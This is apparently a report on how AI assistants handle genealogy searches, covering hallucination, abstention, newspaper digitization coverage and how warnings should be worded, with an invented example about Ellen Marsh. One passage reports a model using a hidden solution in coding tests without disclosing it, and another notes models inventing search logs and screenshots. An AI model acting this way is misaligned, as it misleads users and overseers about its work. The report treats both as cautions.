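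Developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, because guessing can raise a model's accuracy score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

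Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *L*, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

L / (1 + L).

Suppose a family historian decides that adding a wrong sister to the tree is nine times as bad as adding the right one is good. A model should then give a name only if it is more than 90% sure, so it should leave out a name it is 60% sure of. GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini when the questions stated the rule.

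Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers. The check would also miss errors that a model repeats, which were common in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

People asking about an ancestor usually assume there is something to find. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond when there isn't. They combined parts of real names into 62,411 invented terms, events, places and titles, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", none of which appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models treated these inventions as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant.

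Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the same pattern. When asked about invented events, works and places, it failed to abstain on 9% of questions about whether they existed and 28% of questions about where they were. So a descendant may do better to ask whether any record of Ellen's burial exists before asking where her grave is.

These results probably have some bearing on rare subjects as well as invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on real subjects that appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, but only 0.31 with abstention on common subjects. The test left out people's names, so the comparison with Ellen is indirect.

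A refusal can also contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which a model abstained, and 11 included a false claim about something related. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", one model's answer correctly cast doubt on the crash, then described a train derailment that had supposedly delayed a Delta plane in Atlanta. An assistant might similarly report that it can't find Ellen, then give a false account of the town's laundries.

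### Signs of guessing inside a model

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined whether a model's internal activity differs between recalling a fact and guessing. They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model chooses its next word. If this changed the output a lot, the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject, and if it changed the output little, the answer was a guess unconnected to the subject.

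A model that gave Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago would be making the first kind of error. Obama and Chicago appear together in many documents, so the model strongly associates them, but that association is the wrong one for the question.

For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of Llama's answers were unconnected guesses, 5% were right, and 1% came from misleading associations. Detectors trained on Llama's internal activity also caught guesses more reliably, scoring 91% to 93% for them but only 58% to 69% for misleading associations. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so a coin toss would score 50%. Most errors about someone like Ellen should therefore be the kind that a developer can catch.

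Even if a model declines to answer most of the questions it would have guessed on, most of the answers it still gives may be wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse when it was guessing. It then refused 82% of the questions it would have guessed on, 28% of those involving a misleading association, and 29.5% of those it had been answering correctly. If these rates also hold for the least-viewed subjects, then out of 100 questions the model would still give about 17 guesses and one misleading association, and it would keep three or four of its five right answers. Only about one in six of the remaining answers would be right.

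Other training methods may do better. *KARL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for recognizing the limits of its knowledge. On one set of questions, the method reduced Llama 3.1's hallucinations by 38.6% compared with prompting alone, and accuracy rose by 4.0%. A model's stated confidence can also help, but not reliably. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's answers are generally more accurate when it is more confident, but its confidence in wrong answers varies widely.

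All these methods deal with whether a model should answer, not why it can't. The tests don't encourage an explanation either. AbstentionBench, a widely used benchmark, includes questions that are unanswerable for six reasons, but *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that it labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) give the same credit for "I don't know" as for a full explanation of why the model can't answer.

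*PhantomBench* also gives credit for answering that something doesn't exist. That answer is right for an invented strike but would be wrong for Ellen. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots to abstain, probably because they take a lack of results as a sign that the subject isn't real. But a search would also find nothing about a woman whose notice is on unscanned paper.

GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in the *KGHaluBench* (2026) benchmark. The paper proposes a better goal, constructive abstention, in which a model that declines a question also explains how users can find reliable information themselves. In Ellen's case, that explanation requires data about newspapers and archives that a language model is unlikely to have memorized.

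### Lists of what exists and what is online

A datasheet is a document that answers standard questions about how people assembled a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first posted in 2018. One question is whether the data is a sample of a larger set and, if so, how representative it is. Henk Alkemade and colleagues adapted the format for libraries, archives and museums in *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets* (2023).

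Newspaper websites often left such questions unanswered when Beelen, Chambers and colleagues reviewed them in 2022. Germany's national newspaper portal acknowledged that its selection wasn't representative but didn't explain how. Only 82% of its articles had searchable text, and users couldn't tell which ones. Belgium's portal gave the dates 1814 to 1970 for its 121 newspapers, but the scans reached 1970 for only one of them, and the site gave no such information about the others. Europeana's newspaper pages had no list of titles. These sites may have improved since.

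The reviewers recommend publishing a list of titles with their dates, the share of each title that is online, the reasons for choosing it, and the quality of the OCR by title, issue or article. An AI assistant would need this information as a table it can query, because a general description of the collection can't show whether it includes issues from a particular town and week.

Three lists would let an assistant distinguish several of the six explanations. A press directory lists the newspapers that were in print, a library catalogue lists those that survive, and a digitization list shows which issues are online. If Ellen's weekly is in the directory but in no catalogue, it is probably lost. If it is in a catalogue but not on the digitization list, it survives but has not been scanned.

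Much of the first list is available for Britain. Researchers can download Living with Machines' data from Mitchell's directories, along with a description of its limits. The project linked each newspaper to where it circulated as well as where it was published. An assistant could use this to suggest a newspaper published in the next town but also sold in Ellen's. The directories are incomplete, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that no other newspaper existed.

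For vital records, the equivalent is a table showing when registration began in each place, which registers survive, and how long the law keeps them closed. This information changes slowly, so one archivist could maintain the table for a whole region.

### Maps, search logs and directions to the archive

Some websites already show coverage visually. Impresso, which covers newspapers from several European countries, draws a timeline for each title, and in 2022 Chronicling America had a map and timeline that its staff updated weekly. A descendant who sees a gap from 1908 to 1915 can understand why a search for 1912 failed. A coverage map should also show newspapers that aren't online, because otherwise a town whose newspapers haven't been scanned will look as if it never had any.

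A search log would list the collections the assistant searched, the spellings and dates it tried, and any records it found but couldn't open. NewsEye, a European newspaper project, let researchers save the steps of an analysis for others to examine. Family historians need a similar record to show that their research was reasonably exhaustive. A log could also include warnings about documents that are hard to retrieve, using risk scores like those from ARGUS.

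The search software should write this log, because a language model may invent one, much as Gemini invented a screenshot for Lyn James. Models also leave out steps they took. In coding tests with the solution hidden among the files, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 used it without disclosing this 70.1% of the time.

If the catalogue lists unscanned material, the assistant can name the archive, the volume and the dates to request. It should copy the reference exactly from the catalogue and include a link, so that archivists don't search for a box that doesn't exist. For sensitive records, it should also say that a failed search doesn't mean the archive is hiding something, as the Red Cross has had to explain.

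### An answer about Ellen Marsh

Suppose a descendant asks whether a newspaper reported the death of Ellen Marsh, a laundress who died on March 3, 1912. Her town had two newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Weekly Herald*. (The town, the newspapers and all the details are invented.) A good answer might read:

> I found no report of Ellen's death, but the newspaper most likely to have printed one is not online. The 1912 press directory lists two newspapers for the town. The *Courier* is online for all of March 1912. I searched it for "Ellen Marsh", "Mrs Marsh" and "E. Marsh", and for the likely misreadings "Walsh" and "March", but none of the results was about her. About one name in five is wrong in the transcription, so it is worth reading the March 9 death notices yourself. Nobody has scanned the *Weekly Herald* after 1900, but the county record office has the 1912 volume on paper, and you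 could ask for the issues of March 8 and 15. The national death index has one Ellen Marsh in this district for January to March 1912, aged 58, who may be your relative. The certificate would give her address and the name of the person who reported the death, which you could compare with what your family knows. I have linked the index entry, the record office's catalogue, the list of searches, and a map of local newspapers.

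The assistant distinguishes the newspaper it searched from the one it couldn't search, and gives the descendant a different task for each. It treats the death in the index as a possible match because another woman could have had the same name. It doesn't describe what a laundress's life was probably like, because the descendant didn't ask and might mistake the description for facts about Ellen.

The AI system doesn't give a percentage chance that a notice exists. Calculating one would require knowing how often the *Weekly Herald* reported the deaths of laundresses, which nobody has measured. The list of missing issues is more reliable and easier to act on.

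If the assistant had no list of scanned issues, it would have to claim less in the second paragraph. It could still report that the search found nothing in the *Courier* and that it couldn't check whether the March issues had been scanned.

### Do people pay attention to warnings?

Many people skip disclaimers, and existing ones are easy to skip. Luxembourg's newspaper chatbot warns in small print that its information may be inaccurate. The European Parliament's Archibot lets users hide its disclaimer.

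Experiments suggest that the wording and position of a warning matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, some people accepted wrong answers.

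In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) studied people comparing cars. Many users relied on information from an AI search tool even when it was wrong. Highlighting low-confidence details in colour made people considerably more likely to notice the errors.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. A long list of searches might therefore make a failed search look more conclusive than it is, which is a good reason to name the missing newspaper in the first sentence and put the full log behind a link.

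These experiments tested only warnings about whether an answer was right. To test warnings about what a search covered, researchers could show three groups of family historians the same failed search, with no warning, a general disclaimer, or the name of the missing newspaper. They could then count how many people in each group concluded that no notice existed and how many contacted the archive. Naming the newspaper seems likely to work best because people can act on it.

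### Undisclosed training data and unknown totals

When a developer keeps its training data secret, no one else can measure what a model was trained on. Anthropic describes the data for its 5.1 models as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says its crawler doesn't visit pages that require a login. That probably excludes much subscription newspaper text from the crawl, but a private dataset could include some.

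Publishing a full list of training documents would be of limited help, because even if Ellen's notice were on the list, the model would probably not have learned her age from a single mention. A system can be much more definite about the documents it searches, since it can check whether an issue is in its index. It can therefore describe in detail what its search covers, and label anything it learned in training as unsourced.

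For many places, nobody knows how many newspapers or registers once existed, so an assistant can't calculate what percentage of them its sources cover. It can still list the known gaps. Telling Ellen's descendant that the 1912 volume of the *Weekly Herald* is not online is useful even if another newspaper has been lost and no record of it survives.

Researchers can also estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose that a directory names 40 newspapers for a county, a library catalogue names 30, and 24 are on both. The catalogue therefore includes 24 of the directory's 40, or 60%. If it includes the same share of all newspapers, its 30 titles imply a total of

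40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The two lists together name 46, so about four newspapers would be missing from both. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a newspaper more likely to be on the other. But a newspaper that closed after six weeks could easily be missing from both the directory and the library. The true total is therefore probably higher than 50, and an assistant should present the estimate as a likely minimum.

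### When to leave the warning out

Users soon learn to ignore warnings if a tool attaches one to everything. An overly cautious system can also withhold good answers. Jung and Gonen found that the models most likely to abstain on invented subjects also tended to abstain more on real ones. *KGHaluBench* warns that declining too many questions can make a model much less useful.

An assistant should say what its sources don't cover when the gap could change what the user does next. This is nearly always true of a failed search. It is also true of a single match for "Ellen Marsh" in a poorly covered county, because the right Ellen Marsh may be in a register that nobody has scanned. But if the assistant finds a notice that gives Ellen's street and names her sister, it can show the page and link to a list of the newspapers it couldn't search.
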